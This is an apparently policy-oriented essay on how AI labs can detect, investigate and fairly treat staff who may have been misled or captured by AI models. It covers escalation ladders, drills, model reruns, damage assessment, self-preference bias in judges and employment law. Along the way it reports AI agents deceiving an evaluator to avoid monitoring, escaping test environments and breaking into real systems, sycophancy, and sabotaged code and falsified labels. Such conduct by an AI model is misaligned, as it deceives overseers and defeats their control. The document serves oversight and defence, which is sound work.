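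The lab treated Ines identically in both versions until Thursday. Her manner, her opinion of the agent and her request were the same, and only the labels differed. A more capable model might have coached her to bring convincing labels, and the private challenge would then have failed. The lab would still have been fairly safe, because correcting the monitor and leaving it on was a good response in either version. An approver who is unsure about an operator should look for a response that is good either way before seeking more evidence about the operator.

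### Small firms

A company of 12 people can't follow the ladder as written. The founder may be the manager, the head of security and the heaviest user of the model, and everyone else probably uses the same model.

Most small firms have less to protect. One that rents a model from a larger developer has no weights to lose. Its irreversible acts are more likely to be sending out customer data, deleting backups, making large payments or giving an agent an administrator's password. It can easily require two people for each of these.

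If no colleague is independent of the model, a delay can partly replace a second approver. The firm could notify all staff of any act on the list and then wait 24 hours before carrying it out. This gives somebody time to object and the person who asked time to reconsider away from the screen. It is weaker than a second approver because 11 busy people may each assume that someone else has read the notice. For the rare act that can't wait, the firm could pay an outside adviser to be on call.

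A small firm could also merge rungs 2 and 3, so that the operator hands over the disputed decisions and the related permissions together. Paid leave is harder, since one absence removes a twelfth of the staff and everyone will know why. The firm should name an outside person, such as a non-executive director or an employment lawyer, to run any inquiry. It should do this before it suspects anyone, because the founder may have taken a side once there is a suspect.

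### When the suspect runs the company

Executives read summaries that models have written and can overrule everyone else, though they may rarely talk to a model for hours. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

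Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to more than one person, and if a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive. It does recommend that the whole industry adopt controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, but Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

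A lab should put its executives under the two-person rule sooner than that. If a chief executive can waive the second approval, a model has to persuade only one person. For executives, the other rungs would have the same triggers but involve different people. A named board member would make the private challenge. At rung 2, someone who had not used the model would read the original test results and brief the executive in place of the model's summary. At rung 3, the board would hand one decision, such as a release, to another executive and leave the chief executive in charge of everything else.

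Boards have other reasons to remove a chief executive, so a rival could misuse this power. A board can also fail by acting too drastically. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 with little explanation, and he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute had nothing to do with a model's influence, but a board with a written trigger and the option of removing the chief executive's authority over a single decision would have a step that is easier to defend than dismissal. If the board puts the chief executive on paid leave, it should hire an investigator who has no stake in who runs the company.

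### Drills and how to score them

A lab can't know whether its ladder works until it has used it, and testing each part separately is not enough. Anthropic's coding monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks in a test, but the company had not tested the whole chain from alert to response or evaluated the quality of its follow-up investigations. According to ai.rud.is, a researcher from METR, which evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

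A full drill would start with an ordinary-looking request and follow it to an outcome. A volunteer plays the operator from a script, and the people who run the ladder respond as they would in a real case. The operator should be uncompromised in half of the scripts. If the operator is compromised in every drill, staff will learn to escalate every time, which will produce false positives.

These measures and targets are proposals for a first year.

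| What to measure | Target | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bad requests that second approvers refuse | 18 of 20 | They may refuse everything, so count the sound requests they pass too |
| Time from a staged dangerous act to a block | Under 30 minutes, day or night | People react faster when they expect a drill |
| Sound characters who get no further than rung 2 | 9 of 10 | The script may make their innocence obvious |
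| Access that still works an hour after a removal order | None | Testers may check the person's login and forget agents and keys |
| Real restrictions that outlast their time limit | None | Managers may renew orders out of habit |

Even if second approvers refused all 20 planted requests, the lab could conclude with 95% confidence only that they would miss fewer than about 15% of such requests. To get a larger sample, it would need to keep planting requests throughout the year. This would also keep approvers alert, since they would sometimes find something.

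Everyone should know that drills happen, but not when. The lab should never make an employee believe they are under suspicion as part of a drill, because the distress would be real and the next person to be challenged privately might assume it was only a drill. At least one drill a year should have a junior employee block an act by a vice president. If the junior employee hesitates, the lab learns that its promise of support isn't yet believable.

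The drill scripts also need protection from the models. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of future training data. A lab should write its scripts without help from any model that might feature in the drills, and store them where its models can't read them. Staff should still be able to read the ladder, including the triggers and time limits.

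## Checking the model and the work it touched

The agent that misled Ines is still running while she is on paid leave. It may have told other evaluators that the password folder held only test data, and engineers may be relying on work she approved. The lab therefore needs to run an inquiry into the model alongside its inquiry into Ines. No lab seems to have published a procedure that connects the two, so the sequence proposed here combines steps that labs and intelligence agencies have taken separately.

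### The inquiry into the model

The team starts by copying the conversations, before anyone changes or questions the model. It should also record the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, the files it read and the actions it took. The chat alone may not explain what happened, because an outsider could have planted instructions in a document that the model opened. The team should save a copy of the model itself, so that investigators can still study any fault after engineers repair it.

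Investigators can then put the model back in the same situation repeatedly, which they can't do with a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company uses this method to investigate Claude models that broke into real computer systems during security tests. Its researchers rerun the models with small changes to their environment and examine the models' internal state.

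Suppose the team reruns Ines's conversation from just before the agent described the folder, 100 times with the monitor covering the folder and 100 times without. If the agent makes the false statement 60 times with the monitor and 5 times without, the statement probably had something to do with avoiding scrutiny. If the two counts are similar, the agent may have misread the folder.

Next, the team restricts or pauses the model. It can do this on weaker evidence than it would need to restrict Ines, because a pause delays work but damages nobody's reputation. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It resumed most of this work after adding software to detect escape attempts. A pause has to cover every copy of the suspect version, including agents that colleagues have left running.

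Work can continue on a version of the model saved before the fault appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before this behavior began.

The team should then search everyone's work logs, within the lab's privacy rules, to find other people who had similar exchanges. The search should cover what the agent did, such as making the false statement or asking for less monitoring. Models rarely repeat themselves word for word, so the team should also look for different people making the same odd decision. Anthropic found three of its break-ins by reviewing old tests after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and thezvi points out that Anthropic had not noticed them before.

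A lab can search only the records it has kept. For eleven months, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had one of its own models search the transcripts it still held. Apart from deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Using the company's own model would be harder to defend if the search were about what the model had told people rather than what they had asked for.

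In February 2026, the automated checks listed in Anthropic's risk report centred on its coding tool and proposed code changes. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it happens, to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

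In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged the impact minimal and notified each government agency involved. The August announcement concerns harmful acts by agents and does not mention agents misleading employees, but investigators in a case like Ines's could start from the same logs.

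### Assessing the damage

The last step is to review what the operator approved. Intelligence agencies call this a damage assessment. After catching a spy, an agency works out what the spy could reach, what the spy gave away, and which sources and operations it can no longer trust. The agency usually treats anything the spy could reach as suspect until someone shows otherwise, whereas a prosecutor has to prove particular acts.

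The agency may also have to revise what it believes. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994, betrayed many of the CIA's Soviet sources, which helped Moscow feed the CIA information through agents Moscow controlled. In 1995 the CIA's director, John Deutch, told Congress that the CIA had passed on reports from agents it knew or suspected Moscow controlled, without warning the officials who read them.

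Melissa Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, argues that damage assessments must also cover judgements shaped by AI. A model that helps with intelligence analysis selects some reports and leaves out others before an analyst reads anything. If an agency later finds that the model was distorting its analysis, repairing the model does not correct the conclusions it already influenced. Officials would need to know which judgements to reopen and which decisions relied on them, so the agency must record which products each model influences.

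Graves compares such a model to Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Philby stole secrets, but his position also let him influence how British and American intelligence understood the Soviet Union. Graves gives no example of an agency that has had to reopen its judgements because of a model, but the need could arise soon. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director said AI tools would help draft key judgements within the next couple of years.

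An AI lab has a similar problem because approved work feeds into later work. Suppose engineers had used six months of Ines's "false alarm" labels to tune the monitor. Revoking her permissions would not fix a monitor that had learned to ignore attempts to read passwords.

Reviewers can mistakenly approve flawed training environments even when no model has influenced them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about such environments as false alarms, so models kept training in them. During a freeze on changes that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Dismissed warnings are a good place to start a review, because people seldom look at them again.

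The table lists proposed ways for someone who has not used the suspect model to recheck each kind of work. It includes code and labels partly because *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which models sabotaged code and falsified labels.

| What the operator approved | How to recheck it |
|---|---|
| A release, or wider access for the model | Put it on hold if possible, and decide again from the original evidence |
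| A dismissed alert or failed test | Relabel the alert or rerun the test without seeing the first verdict |
| Code | Work out what the change does before reading the model's explanation |
| Labels or training data | Find out which models and monitors learned from them |
| A summary for managers | Compare it with the source documents and tell its readers about any errors |

A lab cannot recheck everything, so it has to choose what to recheck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. The recheck should start from the operator's first use of the suspect version, which may have come well before the first suspicious act.

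Suppose Ines approved 600 items in that time, and 20 of them could do serious harm if wrong. The team could reopen all 20 and a random sample of 60 from the other 580. If all 60 were sound, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 580 were bad, which could still mean nearly 30 items. If the sample contained two or three bad items, the team should reopen the rest.

### When the model needs correcting, not its users

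Sometimes the second inquiry shows that the main problem was the model, not the operators. In a well-documented example from consumer chats, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and internal signals. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

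Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

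User approval was a particularly poor guide here because it had probably helped cause the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI corrected the model and its own tests, and promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. Trying to correct 500 million weekly users would have made no sense. If several evaluators at a lab start approving weak work soon after a model update, the lab should likewise examine the update before putting each of them through the ladder of responses. It should give little weight to their satisfaction with the model, and should start a check even if a colleague has only a vague feeling that something is off.

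A lab might take much longer than OpenAI to notice a problem, because a model that misled six evaluators would generate few complaints. A rollback also does not reverse decisions that people have already made. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting users who had acted on the sycophantic advice, which would hardly have been practical, but a lab can contact its own staff who acted on a model's advice.

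### Keeping the suspect model out of the inquiry

A team with thousands of pages of logs will want an AI system to summarise them. The team should not use the suspect model or a closely related one, because the summary determines what investigators notice, and many models judge their own work too leniently.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as reviewers of code and other actions. The models tended to judge an action more favourably when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when it appeared in a fresh one. Starting a new session therefore helps, but it does not remove a preference for related models' output.

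That preference is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), every family tested favoured its own, even though no judge rated its own text. Some models instead underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

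How closely the models are related matters too. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested AI judges on models trained on data from a relative of the judge. The measured bias averaged 19.3% when the relative had been trained on the judge's output, 8.9% when the relative and the judge belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they shared only a family. A monitor trained on the suspect model's output might likewise be more closely related to that model than its name suggests.

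A second opinion from a model in the same family helps only a little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second opinion of this kind raised a model's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions containing a misleading appeal to authority. A checker from another family did better on three of the four biases tested, but the best checker depended on the bias.

These studies are about rating answers and actions, and none tests whether a model would leave something out when summarising evidence against itself. Models can criticise work that concerns them. For example, according to thezvi, Claude's review of Anthropic's August risk report, included in the report itself, raised one of the concerns he had. But readers cannot tell from such a review what the model left out.

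The team could search the logs for relevant passages using a model from another developer, run on the lab's own machines so that the logs stay inside the lab. People should read the original text of the passages it finds, along with a random sample of the rest. No model should give a verdict on the operator. Investigators may question the suspect model but should treat its answers as claims to check.

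At an AI lab, every available investigator may use the suspect model daily. There seems to be no published guidance on this, so the following is also a proposal. Excluding all of them would leave nobody who knows what the model's ordinary output looks like, so they could instead declare how they use it and switch to an unrelated model until the case closes, including in their email and note-taking software. Each should write down their own assessment of the main conversations before discussing them with the others.

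At least one investigator should come from outside and have no working history with the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and one of them could do this job. If people who use the model daily find a conversation normal and the outsider finds it manipulative, the panel should read it in full before deciding who is right.

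### What the findings mean for the operator

Evidence that the model misled Ines makes it more likely that she was compromised. But she may be less dangerous once the lab has paused the model, so the same evidence can justify restoring her permissions.

In the earlier example with a second approver, removing the operator's permissions did 20 units of harm and averted 99, so the threshold was about 17%. If pausing the model reduces the harm that removal averts from 99 units to 10, the threshold rises to 67%. The lab could then restore her permissions even if the new evidence had raised the probability of compromise from 20% to 60%. This reasoning works best when the model has deceived the operator. A captured operator may remain loyal to a paused model, so the pause would avert less of the harm.

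The lab should therefore show the operator what the model got wrong and see what she does next. The movements in the table are proposals.

| Finding | Effect on the operator's place on the ladder |
|---|---|
| The model misled several people in the same way | Down, once she has seen the correction and others have rechecked her work |
| The model misled only her, and she corrects the decision | Down, with extra sampling of her approvals for a few months |
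| She secretly tries to regain contact with the model | Up |
| She openly argues that the lab should restore it | No change |
| Records are missing through no fault of hers | No change, and restrictions still expire on time |
| She deleted records that she had a duty to keep | Up, because of the deletion |
| The model did nothing wrong | Off the ladder, and into an ordinary procedure if one is needed |

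A finding that the model did not steer her should not count against her by default. It means she was not compromised, and the lab needs another explanation for what she did. The model may have given her an accurate answer with suitable warnings that she was too rushed to read, in which case she needs training or a lighter workload. Its argument may have been correct, in which case her decision may have been too. If she planned the breach herself and blamed the model afterwards, the lab should use its normal misconduct procedure.

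The fault may also lie with whoever set up the task. In the security tests that led to the break-ins, Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic thinks the set-up contributed to what the models did, though it also found fault with the models.

Finding no fault in the model is weaker evidence than showing that it behaved properly. If the team reran the model a hundred times and never saw the behaviour, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 3% of runs, and Ines may have had thousands of exchanges with the agent. If the checks find no fault, the team should decide her case on what she did and keep checking the model after the case has closed.

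## Protecting the accused, dissent and the return to work

Deciding cases on what people did also protects those under suspicion, because investigators who have settled on a suspect can find support for their theory almost anywhere. In the 1990s the FBI settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, when the spy it was looking for was Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents.

### The Kelley case

Kelley, whose job was catching spies, had broken the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official whom the FBI suspected of working for Moscow, but someone warned the Russians before the FBI could catch Bloch in the act. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and that investigators eliminated everyone but him. When the FBI began looking for a second mole after arresting Aldrich Ames in 1994, it focused on Kelley because of the Bloch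 leak, according to The Washington Times (2011). Elimination works only if the list of suspects includes the culprit, and this list left out Hanssen, who had leaked the investigation from inside the FBI.

The FBI secretly searched Kelley's house, followed him around the clock and tapped his phones. It used a pretext to get him to take a polygraph test, which he passed. Then an agent posing as a Russian contact knocked on his door and offered him a passport and a way out of the country. The next morning Kelley reported the visit to a senior FBI official, who was leading the investigation of him. According to Kelley's lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators concluded that only a brilliant spy could have beaten the polygraph and seen through the trap. They also found a hand-drawn map of a park near his home where they had spotted Russian agents. The map showed his jogging routes, but they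 thought it marked places where he left documents.

Investigators confronted the CIA officer Brian Kelley in August 1999 and told him that he might face a capital charge, according to Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011). Moustakas said that they also told Kelley's sisters, daughters, friends and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him with pay, and he spent the next year and a half at home, although eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed him. The case against him collapsed only when the FBI obtained a Russian file containing a recording of the spy. Even then, some of the team argued that Kelley must have used an intermediary, until someone recognised the voice as Hanssen's. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001 and later exonerated Kelley, who returned to the CIA to teach other spy catchers about the mistakes in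 the case.

The official account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), which refers to Kelley only as "the CIA suspect". The inspector general found the initial choice of suspect understandable but criticised what followed. The squad lost some of its objectivity, partly because it believed a scientific process had identified him. Senior managers had serious doubts but deferred to the squad. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that expressed no doubt about his guilt and withheld crucial weaknesses in the proof. The CIA's investigators were too junior in the partnership to counter the FBI's view. David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that he would do nothing differently. Those leads are a fair defence of how the case began, but they don't excuse how it was later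 handled.

Wrongly suspecting Kelley also helped the real spy, Hanssen. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search. Hanssen found the investigation in the FBI's computer system in the spring of 1999 and learned the suspect's name within a day. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, this discovery and debt were the two reasons he started spying again that year. A lab that settles on one evaluator as its suspect could similarly stop looking at her manager or at the model.

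Hanssen, unlike Kelley, had a history of security breaches. He had hacked into colleagues' hard drives, then passed it off as a demonstration of a security flaw. Later he tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer and said he needed it to connect a colour printer. Neither act proved espionage, but the inspector general thought his security breaches showed he was unfit for access to sensitive information. The FBI recorded none of them in his personnel or security file. If it had restricted people's access because of such breaches, it would have restricted Hanssen's without having to work out whether he was a spy.

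The polygraph and the fake Russian also illustrate an error in reasoning that a lab can rule out in advance. The probability that a suspect is guilty before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(guilty) = P(pass) × P(guilty | pass) + P(fail) × P(guilty | fail).

The same test can't count against an operator both when they pass and when they fail. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that an operator is guilty and a 70% chance that the operator will pass a lie detector test. If a pass would raise their estimate of guilt to 25%, a fail would have to lower it to about 8%, which is absurd. A lab would also be counting both results against the operator if it treated a fluent answer to a private challenge as proof of coaching and a hesitant answer as proof of dependence on the model. Before each test, the investigator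 should write down which result would count in the operator's favour, because a test with no such result isn't worth running.

### An accusation that could discredit anyone

A dishonest manager could do deliberately what the FBI did by mistake. Suppose an evaluator objects to a release, and her manager shifts the discussion away from the test results by claiming that a model has manipulated her. Her denial proves little, because a deceived operator would sincerely deny it too. Her arguments are suspect, because a model might have supplied them. If she used AI to draft her memo, as most of her colleagues would have done, the logs will contain text that looks like the source of her opinion.

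The best reason for a lab not to have a procedure for compromised operators is that it could be used to dismiss dissent. The people most open to the accusation are also those whose disagreement the lab most needs. Someone accused of theft can be cleared when the missing item turns up, but no comparable discovery would clear an evaluator accused of being compromised by an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months before the breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that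 the models could ship on time. With a procedure for compromised operators, they could also have questioned whether a model had prompted the warning, which would have given them another way to dismiss it.

Without a procedure, though, managers could still make the accusation informally, with no standard of evidence or time limit. A lab can do more by reducing what an accuser stands to gain. The simplest proposal is to keep the concern separate from the person who raised it, since even a compromised evaluator can be right about a test. If the evaluator comes under suspicion, someone who has not used the model would take over her objection and decide it by the original deadline. Anyone whose work she criticised should also have no part in starting or deciding her case.

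### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have alleged that a model captured or influenced anyone. The dispute is about confidentiality rules, and a lab acting on a suspicion of compromise would often rely on the same kind of rule.

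OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

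*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, gives separate explanations for Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said elsewhere that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models possible to monitor. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and said that she had asked IT to remove her access but IT had failed to do so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

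Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. Some of that account would be easy to check, such as whether Wang asked IT to remove her access. Other evidence is ambiguous. According to Constantin, OpenAI examined the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. People use that setting both to hide misconduct and for ordinary privacy, so it would be strong evidence of misconduct only if OpenAI's rules had required the researchers to keep those messages.

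Two of the researchers' complaints would apply to any procedure for suspected compromise. They said they had no chance to answer an allegation about a board-level memo because nobody had raised it with them. They also said colleagues no longer knew what was allowed, and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may avoid acceptable conduct. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal.

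### A dispute between companies over AI interests

Some employees will disagree with their employer about the models themselves. In his September 2026 essay *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attacked Anthropic's approach to model welfare, the idea that an AI system may have interests that people should protect. He argued that AI systems are not conscious and have no rights, and that training them to think otherwise could make them impossible to control.

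The essay quotes the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude: "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient". A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally. Anthropic also interviewed an older model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences on retirement and gave it a blog. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is "open to the idea" that AI could become conscious, according to *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* (Yildirim, 2026).

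An engineer at Anthropic who says that Claude's interests may matter is therefore close to repeating company policy, while the same remark at Microsoft would contradict the head of AI. A detector that counted this belief as a sign of compromise would mostly measure where someone worked. Calls for caution are an equally poor sign. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for a slower pace of AI development, and nobody could sensibly investigate them all.

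Suleyman's best argument is about evidence from models, not the loyalty of staff. He thinks Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes that status as uncertain. If an operator asks to delay a model's retirement because of what the model told her, the person who decides should look for reasons that don't depend on the model's statements.

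### What the law allows

Employment and privacy law would block some responses. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring a current employee to have a medical examination unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the rule, says the employer generally needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition is impairing the employee's work or making the employee dangerous. It counts psychological tests designed to reveal a mental disorder as medical examinations. Agreeing with a chatbot is not objective evidence of a medical condition, so a lab that sent an operator to a psychiatrist for that reason would probably break the law. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie-detector tests,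 with narrow exceptions such as some investigations of theft or sabotage.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits how a lab can monitor staff for signs of compromise. The employer needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for monitoring, and may collect only the data that purpose requires. Consent is rarely a safe basis because employees can hardly refuse. Staff must normally know about the monitoring, and if it is likely to pose a high risk to them, the employer must assess that risk beforehand. The regulation gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions or philosophical beliefs, which could well include a note that an engineer thinks models have rights. It also restricts the use of software alone to make decisions with serious effects, so a high score from an insider-risk detector should never trigger a suspension automatically.

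Covert monitoring is hard to justify legally in Europe, but it is not always unlawful. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the secret filming of Spanish supermarket cashiers over ten days because the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft. A lab with evidence of a particular unauthorised transfer could make a similar argument, but not if it secretly read every evaluator's chats without a specific suspicion.

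Whistleblower law protects some kinds of dissent. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from using such agreements or retaliation to block certain disclosures. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

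The protection covers staff who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, and a complaint would not qualify merely because it alleges that a lab mistreats its models. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

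If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, SB 53 requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. European Union law also puts the burden of proof on the employer once a whistleblower has suffered a detriment, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. A lab would struggle to meet either standard if it suspended a critic for being "under the model's influence", but would have a much better chance if it had a dated record of an unauthorised transfer and had treated other people the same way for similar transfers.

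### Safeguards and their costs

The safeguards in the table are proposals to limit the misuse of an accusation. Each slows the lab or gives more people information about the case.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on acts | Suspicion of people for their opinions or their job | The lab acts later against a captured operator who has not yet done anything |
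| An independent decider | Investigators judging their own theory | A day or two per decision, and another person who knows about the case |
| Written reasons | Charges too vague to answer | Several hours of drafting, and a document that could leak |
| A right of reply | Decisions based on facts the operator could have corrected | Up to five working days, and the operator learns some of what the lab knows |
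| Protected reporting channels | Silence from people who fear their manager | Some mistaken or tactical reports, and managers who hear of some problems late |
| Full pay during leave | Punishment before a finding | Salary, some of it for people who turn out to be guilty |

The lab can avoid most of the delay by restricting the operator first and hearing them afterwards. An engineer can block a transfer in seconds without giving anyone a right of reply. If the lab then removes a permission, it can do so immediately, give written reasons within 24 hours and allow the operator five working days to reply. Only a lasting outcome, such as dismissal, has to wait for the reply.

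The lab has good reason to keep the details of its monitoring secret, since the operator might pass them to the model, but secrecy makes it harder to treat the operator fairly. The lab can usually leave out the method and still tell the operator what they are suspected of doing, when, and which rule it would break. If the case depends on evidence that the operator can't see, the lab may use it to justify a short restriction but should not base a final decision on it. This will sometimes let a guilty person keep their job, though two-person approval limits the damage they can do.

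An independent decider is of little use if investigators choose what the decider sees. After the Kelley case, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that prosecutors participate fully in counterintelligence investigations once suspicion falls on a specific person. It also wanted the lawyers who oversee wiretap applications to have direct access to the case agent and the underlying source material. A lab could do the same by giving the decider the original logs along with the summary. It could also require investigators to attach their best case for innocence and state how many of them disagree with the conclusion. Szady's managers might have acted differently if they had read at the start of a report that a third of the team believed the suspect.

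Paid leave should cover everything the person would have earned. Many lab employees receive much of their pay in shares that they acquire gradually, so someone who stops acquiring shares during leave could lose more than they receive in salary.

A captured operator could exploit these protections by filing a safety complaint, on a model's advice, the night before transferring a file, so that any response looked like retaliation. The lab should block the transfer and still investigate the complaint, which might be correct. Protection for a disclosure to the attorney general does not cover sending model weights to a stranger, and a lab that wrote down its triggers beforehand can show that it would have blocked the transfer even without the complaint.

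### Coming back to work

If the inquiry clears an operator, she should get all of her access back the same day, because a staged return would imply that some suspicion remained. Restoring access in stages makes sense when a model did steer an operator into a breach but she is keeping her job.

The lab should not ask the operator to say she has changed her mind, because no test can show that she has. A compromised operator could lie about it, and an honest one might refuse to recant because she still thinks the model was right about something. Lemoine still believed in AI sentience long after he lost access to LaMDA, so a test of belief would have kept him out for good. Google could instead have asked whether he would keep documents inside the company and take his concerns to the people authorised to hear them.

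The evidence for a return should therefore be about conduct and controls. It should show that the team has rechecked the affected work, that the operator has seen what the model got wrong and helped to correct the decisions that relied on it, and that she has not tried to get around the restrictions. The lab can lift a restriction once the probability that she is still influenced falls below the threshold for keeping it, and it does not need to be certain. Pausing the model and requiring two-person approval have already raised the thresholds. These stages are a proposal for someone who normally makes about ten approvals a week.

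| Stage | What the operator may do | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Ordinary work with an unrelated model, but no approvals | A meeting about what the model did and which decisions have changed |
| Weeks 2 to 7 | Approvals with a countersignature | A reviewer has rechecked 60 of them and found none that nobody can explain |
| From week 8 | Approvals alone, except for acts that always need two people | Nothing; this is normal access |
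| Decided separately | Work with the model that misled her | Engineers have corrected and retested it, and someone else agrees that she needs it |

Sixty sound approvals would support the same limit of about 5% bad decisions as the sample of Ines's work. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 approvals, or 30 weeks, which is too long to keep someone on probation for having believed a false statement. A patient operator could also behave well throughout a probation of any length, so the two-person rule still applies afterwards.

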